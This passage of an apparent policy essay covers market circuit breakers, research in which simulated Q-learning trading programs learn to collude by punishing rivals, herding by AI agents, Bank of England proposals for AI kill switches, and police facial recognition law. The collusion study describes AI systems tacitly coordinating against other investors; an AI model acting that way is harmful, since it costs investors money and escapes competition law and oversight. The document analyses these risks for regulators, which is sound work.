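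The effectiveness of pre-trade limits also depends on how firms set them. In May 2022, ten years after Knight, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the bank had no limit that would have refused the whole order. The rest reached an execution algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and several European share indices briefly fell. The software had displayed 711 warnings, but the trader could dismiss them all without reading beyond the first few lines. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024.

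### August 2015 and March 2020

The new price bands had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, when a slump in Chinese shares led to heavy selling in New York. The S&P 500 fell only about 5% at its worst, so the market-wide circuit breaker was not triggered. But the bands on individual securities caused 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds, according to an SEC staff study.

Many of the pauses affected exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a single share. Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, many of the underlying shares had opened late or were paused themselves, so the firms could not tell what the funds were worth or protect themselves by trading the shares. One large S&P 500 fund fell by 26%. An investor whose holding was worth $10,000 before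 the fall would have received about $7,400 by selling at the lowest price, although the underlying shares were worth about $9,500.

Each trading pause had followed its rule, but the rules treated a fund and the shares it held as unrelated. Over the next few years the exchanges changed how they calculate the price bands and how they reopen a paused security. They could still correct these safeguards even though an entire industry had organised its trading around them.

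China suspended its first market-wide circuit breaker after four days of trading in January 2016. The rule paused trading for 15 minutes if an index of large Chinese companies fell 5%, and ended trading for the day if it fell 7%. The index reached both thresholds on the first day and again on the fourth, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. Because the thresholds were so close together, investors who saw the first pause had good reason to sell before the second halt prevented them from doing so. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Hui Chen and colleagues (2024) use a mathematical model to show how this rush can make prices more volatile as they approach a threshold.

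The American version worked much better when the pandemic began. It paused the market on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, each time after a 7% fall, and the decline never reached the 13% threshold. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the pauses had worked as intended and found little sign of a rush to sell beforehand. Its members had an interest in defending their own system, but the contrast with 2015 supports their conclusion. A market-wide pause stops trading in shares and in the funds that hold them at the same time.

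The pauses did not keep prices up. On 16 March trading stopped a second after it began, and the S&P 500 still ended the day 12% lower. A circuit breaker should not prevent a fall that reflects real news, and the news was terrible. It also could not supply cash to investors who needed it, and they sold even US government bonds, normally among the easiest investments to sell. The automatic pauses gave people time to act, but a public institution, the Federal Reserve, had to buy roughly $1 trillion of those bonds within weeks to steady that market.

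These events support the view that law can steer a market that depends on automation. Regulators and exchanges imposed new controls on systems already in use, and no firm could gain an advantage by ignoring them. But regulators and exchanges usually acted only after a crash had revealed the problem. The controls also respond to sudden price movements, so they would miss a system that did harm without causing any.

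### How programs could learn to collude

Traders collude when they hold back from competing so they all make more money at other people's expense. People normally have to agree to do this, which leaves evidence such as messages and meetings. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji investigated whether trading programs could reach the same result without communicating.

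A simplified example shows how much the programs can gain by not competing. A share trades at $100, and two programs have information that it is worth $112. Every 1,000 shares they buy together raise the price by $1. If they compete, each does best by buying 4,000 shares. The price rises to $108, and each makes $4 a share, or $16,000. If each buys only 3,000, the price rises to $106, and each makes $6 a share, or $18,000.

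Holding back is hard to sustain because each program is better off if it alone buys more. If one buys 4,500 shares while the other buys 3,000, the price rises to $107.50. The first makes $20,250, which is $2,250 more than if it had held back, and the second makes only $13,500. But if the second program responds to the unexpectedly high price by competing fully for the next two rounds, the first loses $2,000 in each of those rounds and would have done better to hold back.

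Dou and his co-authors did not program any such response. In their simulated market, each program receives information about an asset's value and chooses how much to trade. Other simulated investors also trade, some at random, and a dealer sets the price from the orders it receives. The programs use Q-learning, which estimates how profitable each action is in each situation and updates its estimates after every round. At first the programs often try actions at random, but over many rounds they increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. The programs can observe past prices but cannot send messages.

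The programs regularly earned more than competing traders would. Dou and his co-authors measured this on a scale where 0 is the profit under full competition and 1 is the profit if the programs acted as a single trader. In the example above, an average profit of $17,500 would score 0.75.

The programs learned to hold back in two ways. When there was little random trading and prices reflected information poorly, they learned to punish each other for trading aggressively. If the researchers forced one program to trade more aggressively, the other did the same for a while, and then both returned to holding back. Punishment does not work when there is a lot of random trading, because an unexpected price may have nothing to do with the other program. The programs still held back in that case because of a flaw in how they learned.

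Suppose a program's estimates are $16 for a cautious order and $20 for an aggressive one, and each new result counts for 10% of the revised estimate. In one round, random trades cause the aggressive order to lose $40. Its estimate falls to 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 40, or $14. The program now chooses the cautious order, and once it has stopped experimenting, it never tries the aggressive order again to correct the estimate. Cautious orders suffer smaller losses, so the program is less likely to abandon them this way. If every program has the same flaw, they all trade cautiously and all profit. Dou and his co-authors call this "artificial stupidity".

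In the example, the price reaches $106 instead of $108 when the share is worth $112, so other investors who sell get $2 less per share, and the price reflects less of what informed traders have learned. This wouldn't trigger a circuit breaker, because the price doesn't crash.

The strongest reason for doubt is that real markets differ from the simulation. Q-learning needs very many rounds under stable conditions, whereas real markets change constantly and trading firms use other methods. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel (2022) examined earlier simulations in which similar programs set shop prices, and saw no immediate reason for alarm. Real markets also have more competitors. With ten programs in the example above, one that stopped holding back would gain $7,290 at once and lose $2,410 in each round of punishment, so deterring it would take four rounds instead of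 two. A new firm that had not learned to hold back could take much of the profit.

Some evidence comes from outside simulations, though not from share trading. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. Where two stations competed only with each other, profit margins rose if both appeared to have adopted the software, but not if only one had. The researchers had to infer adoption from changes in how often and how quickly stations altered their prices. Their findings make the simulations harder to dismiss, but do not show that trading programs collude today.

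If firms' programs learned to collude, prosecutors would have difficulty because competition law generally prohibits agreements, and these programs make none. Engineers would also need to know the cause of the collusion to choose a remedy. Removing information about past prices would prevent collusion that depends on punishing rivals for those prices. It would not prevent collusion caused by a flaw in how the programs learn, which calls for more experimentation or more varied programs. A regulator could look for both kinds by running firms' programs together in a simulated market before allowing them into a real one.

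### Whether AI agents would move together

Trading agents might also cause trouble by all selling at once. If 20 funds each have a 10% chance of deciding to sell on a given day, and they decide independently, the chance that at least ten sell on the same day is about one in 140,000. If all 20 use the same model and receive the same information, they may all make the same decision, which would raise the chance to one in ten. Each fund takes no more risk than before, so an inspector who examined the funds one at a time would find nothing wrong.

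Real funds would fall somewhere between these extremes, because they give their models different instructions and data. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee (2025) tested language models in laboratory experiments designed to study herding in people. The models relied more on their own information than people did and were less inclined to copy the crowd, but they could still be led to herd when instructed to maximise profit. This is mildly reassuring about copying, but the 20 funds in the example sell together because they reason alike, not because they copy each other.

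Project Logos may provide better evidence. The Bank of England is running it with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. The project places agents built on language models in a simulated market as portfolio managers, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The researchers want to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. The work was still in progress in late November 2026, and no findings were available.

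### How much trading British firms have handed over

The Bank of England and FCA's survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, published on 26 October 2026, is the best current evidence on how close real markets are to these experiments. Its headline figures, such as the 86% of firms that use AI, come from different groups of respondents. DIGIT reported that 196 firms replied but only 105 completed the full survey, which included the detailed questions on agents.

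Of those 105 firms, about 84 (80%) had deployed AI agents. Some 22% had agents that needed a person's approval for some actions, 46% had agents that could act within fixed rules, and 2%, or about two firms, had broadly autonomous agents. These categories overlap because one firm may run several kinds of agent. Most of the agents helped with office work or programming. At most 9% of firms, or about nine, expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or making payments.

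These percentages give every firm equal weight, so a small insurer counts as much as a large bank. Nine trading firms could account for much of a market's volume or very little of it, depending on their size. The answers are also self-reported, and the firms that answered every question may be more interested in AI than the rest. The share of firms using AI rose from 75% in the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), but the regulators warned that changes in respondents and scope limit the comparison.

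凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times story, reported that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own. Such large firms have long used conventional algorithms that place orders without anyone approving each one, so the restraint presumably applies to newer systems. Competition has not yet forced these firms to hand decisions to agents, but they could change their minds quickly if a rival began to profit from doing so.

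Dependence on suppliers has developed much further. According to DIGIT, third parties provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, but 53% of those the firms considered highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. The three largest companies accounted for 79% of reported relationships with cloud and computing providers. Tech Monitor reported that in the 2024 survey, the top three held 73% of cloud services and 44% of AI models. The two cloud figures may not measure quite the same thing. Neither shows how much computing each firm buys or how important it is, because a contract for staff email and a contract for a trading system can each count as one relationship.

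Even so, the figures suggest how one fault could reach many firms at once. A supplier's faulty update might stop several banks' systems or, worse, leave them running with the same miscalculation. Few firms could detect such a fault themselves. Only 24% claimed a deep understanding of the third-party systems they used, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances, according to 凤凰网. DIGIT found that 94% of firms in the full survey had company-wide AI policies, but only about half said they continued to monitor their systems.

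The survey therefore shows that some kinds of entrenchment are further along than others. A rule for trading agents would still disrupt very little. But many firms already depend on outside companies for important AI systems, so a regulator that wanted them to spread that risk would have to ask them to rebuild working systems.

### The Bank of England's change of emphasis

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for risks to the financial system as a whole. In May 2024 one of its external members, Jonathan Hall, discussed in *Monsters in the deep?* how AI models in trading firms might endanger financial stability (Hall, 2024). According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, he warned that such agents might collude undetected or make markets more volatile, and that heads of trading would be held responsible if they did.

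In October 2025 Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. "I think our job at the moment is to monitor", Hall said. If the Bank noticed a problem, it would tend to speak first to the firms concerned and then to regulators.

In January 2026 the committee accused the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury of a "wait and see" approach that exposed the public and the financial system to serious harm. It recommended AI-specific stress tests, in which firms would work out how they would cope with a market shock caused by AI. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties" by the end of the year, which would let financial regulators supervise the services those companies provide to the industry.

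Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation on 1 April. In a letter to the committee's chair, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), she pointed to the model risk principles the Bank had issued for banks in 2023, its regular surveys, its meetings with firms and its research on herding. She agreed that stress tests were useful and said the Bank was studying AI scenarios to inform its wider tests, but she did not promise a separate AI test. More than a year after gaining the power to designate companies, the Treasury had not yet designated any and was still gathering evidence.

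The Bank had done more than wait, but most of the measures Breeden listed help regulators understand AI or tell firms how existing rules apply to it. None sets a new limit on what a trading agent may do. The Bank could reply that a rule written in 2023 would have been aimed at chatbots that could barely trade. This is Collingridge's dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before its effects are well understood. The survey suggests that Britain is still at that early stage.

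Three months later, Breeden (2026) went further in *Agents of change*, telling a European Central Bank conference on 30 June that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She said it was probably unrealistic to expect a person to oversee everything an agent does. The Bank had preferred rules that apply equally to every technology, but she now asked whether that was still enough. She wanted regulators to consider whether the financial system as a whole could observe and contain agents' behaviour, as well as whether each firm used its models well.

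She raised two possible safeguards. One was a control like a circuit breaker or kill switch, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Existing circuit breakers stop trading after a large fall, whatever caused it. A kill switch aimed at AI could act earlier and leave other traders alone, but someone would have to know which orders came from the faulty model. European rules already require firms to record the algorithm responsible for each order. To stop every agent built on one company's model, an exchange would also need to know which model each algorithm used.

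Such a switch could also be dangerous if it worked too quickly. If those agents were doing much of the buying, removing them all at once would repeat what happened to individual shares in 2010, when trading firms' own safety pauses took buyers out of the market. A safer design might let agents keep buying, or reduce their holdings gradually, but stop them from selling quickly. Regulators would have to test this in advance, because nobody could work it out during a crash.

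Breeden's other suggestion was to give trading agents objectives that include public policy goals. Engineers can change a model's objective after deployment, but only if the agent's owner wants them to. In the 2010 crash, the mutual fund company's algorithm considered only volume. A modest version of Breeden's idea, a rule that slowed sales as the price fell, would have served both the company and the market. The owner's interests diverge from the market's when the owner expects prices to keep falling. An agent that delays selling to protect the market may then get a worse price than its rivals, so its owner will remove the public goal unless a regulator requires all traders to adopt it and can check that they comply.

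The Bank returned to the subject on 11 November, when Hall gave a speech called "Principals and Agents" (Bank of England). He warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Liquidity is the ease with which people can buy or sell without moving the price, and it disappeared in the flash crash.

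The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 said recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control AI agents, individually and in groups. It also warned that common technologies and providers were making the financial system more interconnected. Business Quarter reported that the Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited, but called for safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. The committee was also concerned that agents could move deposits and investments faster than banks and regulators could respond, even if every agent did what its owner wanted.

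The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out what it expects of technology companies and social media platforms as well as the financial firms it already regulates. A technology company could come under financial regulation if its agent arranges loans, makes payments or invests on a customer's behalf, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). But a company that only supplies the underlying model to a bank may remain outside the FCA's reach unless the Treasury designates it as a critical third party.

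## Whether limits on surveillance hold

Unlike restrictions on trading programs, which apply to outside businesses, restrictions on facial recognition apply to a government's own police. Hartzog and Selinger predicted that such restrictions would weaken, and called for a ban instead. British judges, EU legislators and American city councils have since each tried a different way of limiting the technology.

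### From watchlist to stop

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) may list suspects in certain crimes, people wanted by the courts, missing people, and offenders under court orders. The system alerts officers when a passer-by's resemblance to someone on the list exceeds the match threshold, and the officers decide whether to stop the person.

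If there is no alert, the software immediately deletes its numerical description of the passer-by's face and blurs the face on the officers' screen, Holgate and Farbey explain in the High Court judgment *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026). The Met normally deletes the watchlist within 24 hours and the footage within 31 days.

An alert means only that two faces look alike. In February 2024 the software matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community volunteer walking near London Bridge, with a picture of his brother. Officers doubted the match but questioned him anyway and made him prove who he was. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him.

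### How rare errors add up

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested one company's facial recognition software on video of 401 volunteers walking past police cameras. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports the results for a watchlist of 18,000 faces. At a threshold that police have used, the software recognised 89% of listed people and raised a false alert for about one in 5,700 of the others. National police guidance suggests that the false alert rate should usually be below one in 1,000.

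Suppose 100,000 people who are not on the watchlist walk past, along with a few who are.

| False-alert rate | Listed people in the crowd | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,700 | 50 | 45 | 18 | 28% |
| 1 in 5,700 | 10 | 9 | 18 | 66% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 45 | 100 | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 9 | 100 | 92% |

In the second row, the software is wrong about fewer than 0.02% of passers-by, yet two-thirds of the people it flags are not on the list. This happens because people who are not on the list far outnumber those who are.

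A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts, because each extra face is another chance for a mistaken match. With 1,800 faces instead of 18,000, there would be about two false alerts in this crowd instead of 18. But if police shortened the list at random, they would also find only a tenth as many wanted people, so the share of alerts that are false would stay the same. To reduce that share, they would have to remove the people least likely to be in the crowd.

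The Metropolitan Police uses different software, from the Japanese company NEC, and records far fewer mistakes. The entries in its *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) add up to roughly 295 deployments, 4.6 million faces, 2,900 alerts and 1,500 arrests by 16 October. Officers confirmed 17 false alerts, or about one for every 270,000 faces. They counted about 50 other alerts as true without confirming them, but even if all of those were false, about 98% of alerts would have been correct. At the recorded error rate, a permanent network that scanned a million faces a day would still produce about 1,350 false alerts a year. Nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past the cameras unrecognised.

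The mistakes may affect some groups more than others. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the Met recorded ten false alerts in the year to September 2025, and that eight of the people concerned were Black. Whether this indicates bias depends partly on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce at least eight out of ten about 5% of the time, but if 30% were, it would do so only about once in 600 times. A watchlist with many Black faces would also give the software more opportunities to confuse a Black passer-by with somebody on it.

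Laboratory tests have not settled the question. The National Physical Laboratory judged Corsight's software equitable at the threshold used in the table, but only three volunteers triggered false alerts at that setting, even with a watchlist of 180,000. That is too few to reveal any bias that wasn't very large. At a lower threshold, the differences between groups were statistically significant.

### The police case

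Mark Rowley, the head of the Metropolitan Police, argues that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals" technologically, according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) counts 962 arrests made using live facial recognition in the year to September 2025, including that of a man wanted by the courts for nearly ten years. More than a quarter of the arrests were for suspected violence against women and girls. No false alert led to an arrest. Officers wrongly stopped six people and spoke to each for less than five minutes. The force reports that 85% of Londoners support its use of the technology.

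From October 2025 to March 2026 the Met tested facial recognition cameras mounted on street fixtures in Croydon, south London. They scanned about 470,000 faces and produced one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. Police made 173 arrests. Crime fell by 10.5% compared with the year before, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). This does not show that the cameras caused the fall, because there is no comparison with similar areas that had no cameras.

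American research offers somewhat better evidence. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues compared 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 and found that homicide and other serious violence fell more where police had adopted facial recognition. But their study covered police use in general, which in the United States mostly means trying to match a suspect's photograph after a crime, so it provides little evidence about scanning crowds.

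Results also vary greatly by location. Railway police in London spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, which produced one false match and no arrests directly from the technology (Liang, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, 2026). At Croydon's rate, they would have made about 184 arrests.

An arrest total also leaves out the people police stop for other reasons. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, officers used the cameras to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaking their conditions. Police regard such checks as a benefit because offenders know that somebody may be watching. For the other 79, the stop was in effect an extra condition of living in the community, one that no judge had spelled out. The Met makes a strong case that the cameras are accurate and find wanted people, but a weaker case that they reduce crime.

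### What British judges required

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, brought the first major case against live facial recognition. South Wales Police had used it about 50 times between 2017 and 2019, scanning perhaps 500,000 faces. Its watchlists contained 400 to 800 people.

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled partly in Bridges's favour, finding three faults with what the police had done (*The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable*, 2020). The police had no clear rules on whom they could put on a watchlist or where they could use the cameras. They had assessed the risks to people's data on the mistaken assumption that they were not infringing anyone's right to private life. They had not taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. But the judges held that scanning Bridges had been proportionate, because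 the possible benefits were great and the effect on him was minor.

South Wales Police suspended its use of the technology, rewrote its policies and commissioned tests for bias with the Met. The College of Policing, which sets standards for the profession, issued national guidance in 2022, and live scanning then resumed.

The Met revised its policy in September 2024, after Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, sued. The force also paid Thompson a settlement. It may now use the cameras at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect certain events and infrastructure, or where intelligence suggests a particular listed person will appear.

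To find crime hotspots, the Met divides London into hexagons 400 metres across. A hexagon counts as a hotspot if either its crime rate or the growth in its crime rate is in the top quarter for the local police area. Between a quarter and a half of the hexagons can therefore be hotspots at any time. Because the Met compares each hexagon only with others in the same police area, even the safest police areas have hotspots.

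Thompson and Carlo argued that this still left officers too much choice. In April 2026 the High Court disagreed, because the policy's rules limited why, where and for whom officers could use the cameras. The judges refused to admit a mathematician's evidence on how much of London the policy covered. *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) explains that the law requires rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, and that the breadth of a power does not decide whether it is lawful.

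The claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate, and *Bridges* suggests that such an argument would be difficult. The Court of Appeal gave very little weight to the effect of a scan on one passer-by, and held that this weight did not increase because other people were affected too. But Hartzog and Selinger's objection is about what happens when police can scan everyone. A court that considers only the effect of one scan on one person will find little to object to, however many cameras there are.

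Judicial control therefore improved the rules without limiting the amount of scanning. South Wales Police made about 50 deployments in two years. The Met made nearly six times as many in less than ten months of 2026, with watchlists more than 20 times as long. The improvement is still worthwhile because police now publish the results of each deployment, so others can check their claims about false alerts.

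### A British law that is still being written

The High Court declined to consider what might follow from permanent cameras, calling it speculation. Two months later, the Met announced plans to install cameras in the West End and Soho. Campaigners asked it to wait until Parliament had legislated, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). In October, the Met confirmed that permanent cameras would start scanning shoppers on Oxford Street in December, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026).

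Under the law the Home Office proposed on 4 November, the new watchdog could ask a court to ban a police force from using the technology if the force broke the rules. Police would need independent tests for bias, and could scan a crowd only when they believed wanted people might be in the area. But with more than 18,000 people on a watchlist, officers could reasonably believe that about almost any busy street in London. To restrict scanning in practice, Parliament would have to require evidence about particular people or limit the list to people wanted for serious crimes.

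William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of these technologies, welcomed the plan but listed several gaps. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how the law will define necessity and proportionality, which safeguards the statute itself will contain, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. As of 17 November, the government had still not put its Police Reform Bill before Parliament.

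The government has committed £11 million to triple the number of police vans with live facial recognition cameras, and it also wants to use the technology to enforce immigration rules. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) reports that the3million, a group that represents EU citizens in Britain, has warned that mistakes in immigration records could cause officers to stop the wrong people. A stricter match threshold would not prevent these stops, because the software would have correctly matched the person to a faulty record.

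In its response to the government's consultation, Big Brother Watch (2026) complained that the technology had spread without specific legislation. Police reply that existing law permits it, and the High Court agreed. But by the time Parliament votes, police will have vans and fixed cameras in use, and thousands of arrests to cite in favour of keeping the equipment. Legislators could still remove it, and officers would go back to finding people as they did before. The obstacle is political, because anyone who voted for removal would have to answer for the suspects the cameras would have found.

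### The EU's ban and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places since February 2025, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people. They may use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to find suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. The list includes murder, rape and armed robbery, but not ordinary theft.

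These exceptions apply only in countries that pass a law to permit them. A judge or independent authority must authorise each use in advance. In an emergency, police may start without authorisation but must apply for it within 24 hours. If this is refused, they must stop and delete the results. Police may search only for specific people, and they must assess the effects on fundamental rights and notify regulators of each use.

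Most of the Met's deployments would be unlawful under these rules. Its hotspot watchlists can include people suspected of theft, criminal damage or immigration offences, and a senior police officer can approve a deployment without going to a judge.

Member states have responded differently. In July 2025, police in the German state of Hesse began live face matching around Frankfurt's main railway station. With a judge's approval, they may search for missing people, trafficking victims and suspected terrorists. Czech police switched off a system at Prague airport that August, after about seven years of use. IuRe, a Czech digital rights group that had campaigned against it, credited the AI Act. Prague is a direct example of a new law ending police use of an established system.

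In March 2025, Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who took part, although taking part was only a minor offence. Rights groups argued that this violated the EU's AI Act. More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June anyway. Police later said they would not penalise those who had attended, probably more because of the size of the crowd than because of the EU.

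The Hungarian dispute was partly about what counts as live identification. The Act treats identification after a short delay as live, so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a moment, but it does not say how long that delay can be. Searching recorded footage later is a high-risk use, which the Act allows under conditions that do not yet apply. A protester who fears identification has little reason to care whether it happens during the march or the following week. Crow's Nest reported in October 2026 that French police had been using recorded footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters.

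Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* calls the Act's safeguards "at best vague" and easy to circumvent. This fairly describes the Act's distinction between live and recorded images. But the Act still prevents routine scans for ordinary thieves, which British courts have allowed.

### American bans and their reversals

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition. The ordinance also barred them from using information others had obtained with it. Later that year the city had to amend the ordinance because it covered face unlocking on employees' phones.

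San Francisco's ban on facial recognition did not completely stop the police from using it. In 2020 the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported that officers had arrested a man in a gun case after another agency matched his picture. The police said they had not asked for the match. In 2024 the *Washington Post* found that San Francisco officers had since asked outside agencies for at least five searches, none of which produced a match. Police in Austin, Texas, which had its own ban, had obtained at least 13 searches from a neighbouring force. These numbers are small compared with the thousands of searches that some American forces run, so the bans greatly reduced use even though officers evaded them.

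More than a dozen other cities passed bans, including Boston, Minneapolis and Portland, Oregon. Portland also restricted private businesses' use of the technology. Many of these cities had used it little or not at all, so they had less to give up than cities whose police relied on it every day.

Some legislatures soon relaxed their bans on facial recognition. Virginia effectively banned local police from using it in 2021, then allowed it from July 2022 for listed purposes, with accuracy requirements. New Orleans banned it in December 2020, but in July 2022, as murders rose, its council voted to let police use it to investigate violent crimes. *Politico* later examined the first 15 searches police completed under the new rule. Nine produced no match, three of the six matches were wrong, and only one arrest followed.

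New Orleans police then went beyond even the looser rule. In 2025 the *Washington Post* revealed that a private charity, Project NOLA, had been scanning the streets with more than 200 cameras and sending a continuous stream of live alerts to officers' phones. The council had only allowed police to search for particular suspects through a state agency. The police chief suspended the alerts, and city politicians began to consider making them legal. A ban on police operating a surveillance system is incomplete if they can still receive alerts from one that someone else runs.

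Detroit kept facial recognition but accepted court-enforced limits. In January 2020 its police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches. Software had wrongly matched his old driving-licence photograph with blurry footage from the shop, and police held him for about 30 hours. In a 2024 settlement the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that officers would no longer arrest anyone, or put anyone in a photo line-up, based on a match alone.

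The settlement also required Detroit to review cases since 2017 in which police had used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant, and it let a federal court enforce the terms for four years. It covered past decisions as well as future ones, which few of the campaigns against benefit algorithms achieved. But it binds only one police force, and it came more than four years after the wrongful arrest.

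### Suppliers that ignore fines or share data

Limits on police are easier to evade when a private company owns the data. Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs from websites without permission and sells police a tool to search them by face. Between 2022 and 2024, regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it more than €90 million in total for breaking data protection law and ordered it to delete people's data.

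Clearview had no office in the EU and argued that European law did not apply to it. European regulators had found no effective way to collect their fines by October 2025, when noyb, an Austrian privacy group, said the company was still ignoring the regulators and filed a criminal complaint against it and its managers. Britain's regulator also fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned that fine the next year, but in October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that British data protection law did apply and sent the case back.

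Clearview was much easier to restrict at home. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law by agreeing to stop selling access to its database to most private companies in the United States. The company had customers and assets there, so American courts could enforce their orders. European governments can also forbid their own police to buy the service, a remedy that does not depend on collecting money.

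American cities have used their power as customers against Flock Safety, which supplies roadside cameras that read licence plates and record a car's make and colour. Police forces can search one another's records, so each new force makes the network more useful to the others, which is a good example of Arthur's lock-in. Sharing records also means that a city can lose control of its data. In May 2025 *404 Media* reported that a Texas sheriff's officer had searched more than 83,000 cameras around the country for a woman who had had an abortion, and that local police had run searches on behalf of federal immigration agents.

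Austin let its contract lapse that June. In August, Illinois officials found that Flock had given federal border agents access to the state's data, and the city of Evanston ended its contract. Flock removed its cameras there but put them back without permission, so the city ordered it to take them down again and covered them in the meantime. Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Eugene, Oregon, dropped Flock in December 2025, and Santa Cruz, California, followed in January 2026. In October the head of Ulster County, New York, barred county agencies from deploying the cameras, Crow's Nest reported.

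These cities gave up a working system within months, which counts against the claim that police technology always becomes too entrenched to remove. The contracts were short, the cameras stood on poles, and officers could still investigate crimes without them. But Flock has thousands of other customers, and Evanston residents still pass its cameras when they drive through towns that have kept them. A state law limiting who may search the records would protect more people than one city's withdrawal. Opposing the cameras may also attract police attention. Crow's Nest linked to a report that an intelligence centre in Orange County had told police to monitor people who opposed Flock.

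### Surveillance without independent courts

In all these places, people could sue the police, investigate them or vote against the politicians in charge. Research on China shows what can happen when they cannot. In Xinjiang, where the government has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims, police use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch obtained and reverse-engineered its mobile app for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The system combined records from checkpoints, cameras and officials' home visits. It flagged residents for such things as using too much electricity or avoiding their neighbours, and many of its tests were simple rules.

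Officials investigated the people the platform flagged and sent some to detention camps. Thompson's lawsuit won him a settlement and helped bring about a new policy in London, but Uyghurs whom the platform flagged could not ask an independent judge for either remedy. Officials also had no incentive to reduce false alerts, because the government worried less about detaining harmless people than about missing a possible opponent.

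The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman examined the rest of China in *AI-tocracy* (2023), matching reports of unrest with police contracts for facial recognition. They found that local police bought more of the technology after protests. Weather that usually brings protesters out led to less unrest where police had already bought more of it. The companies that won these contracts went on to develop more software, including products for commercial customers.

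In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu studied an earlier system of digital surveillance in China. Counties that adopted it arrested more political activists and spent less on public services. This is some of the best evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' fear that governments will do less for people once machines make people easier to control. China already lacked competitive elections, so the study does not show that the same technology would have this effect in a democracy.

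China restricts facial recognition by businesses. In 2020 a court ordered a wildlife park in Hangzhou to delete a law professor's facial data after he sued over its entry system. National rules that took effect in June 2025 require companies to offer people another way to prove their identity. The same rules allow cameras in public places where public security requires them, and the police have a large say in deciding when it does.

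## Whether human review and redesign correct a working system

Officers questioned Shaun Thompson near London Bridge even though they doubted the software's match. A police force that counts on officers to catch mistaken matches relies on human review, which requires that a person check, approve or be able to overturn a system's output. An institution can also ask engineers to redesign the system so that it makes fewer mistakes or spreads them more fairly. Both remedies appeal to institutions because they can keep using the system.

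### What the law expects of a reviewer

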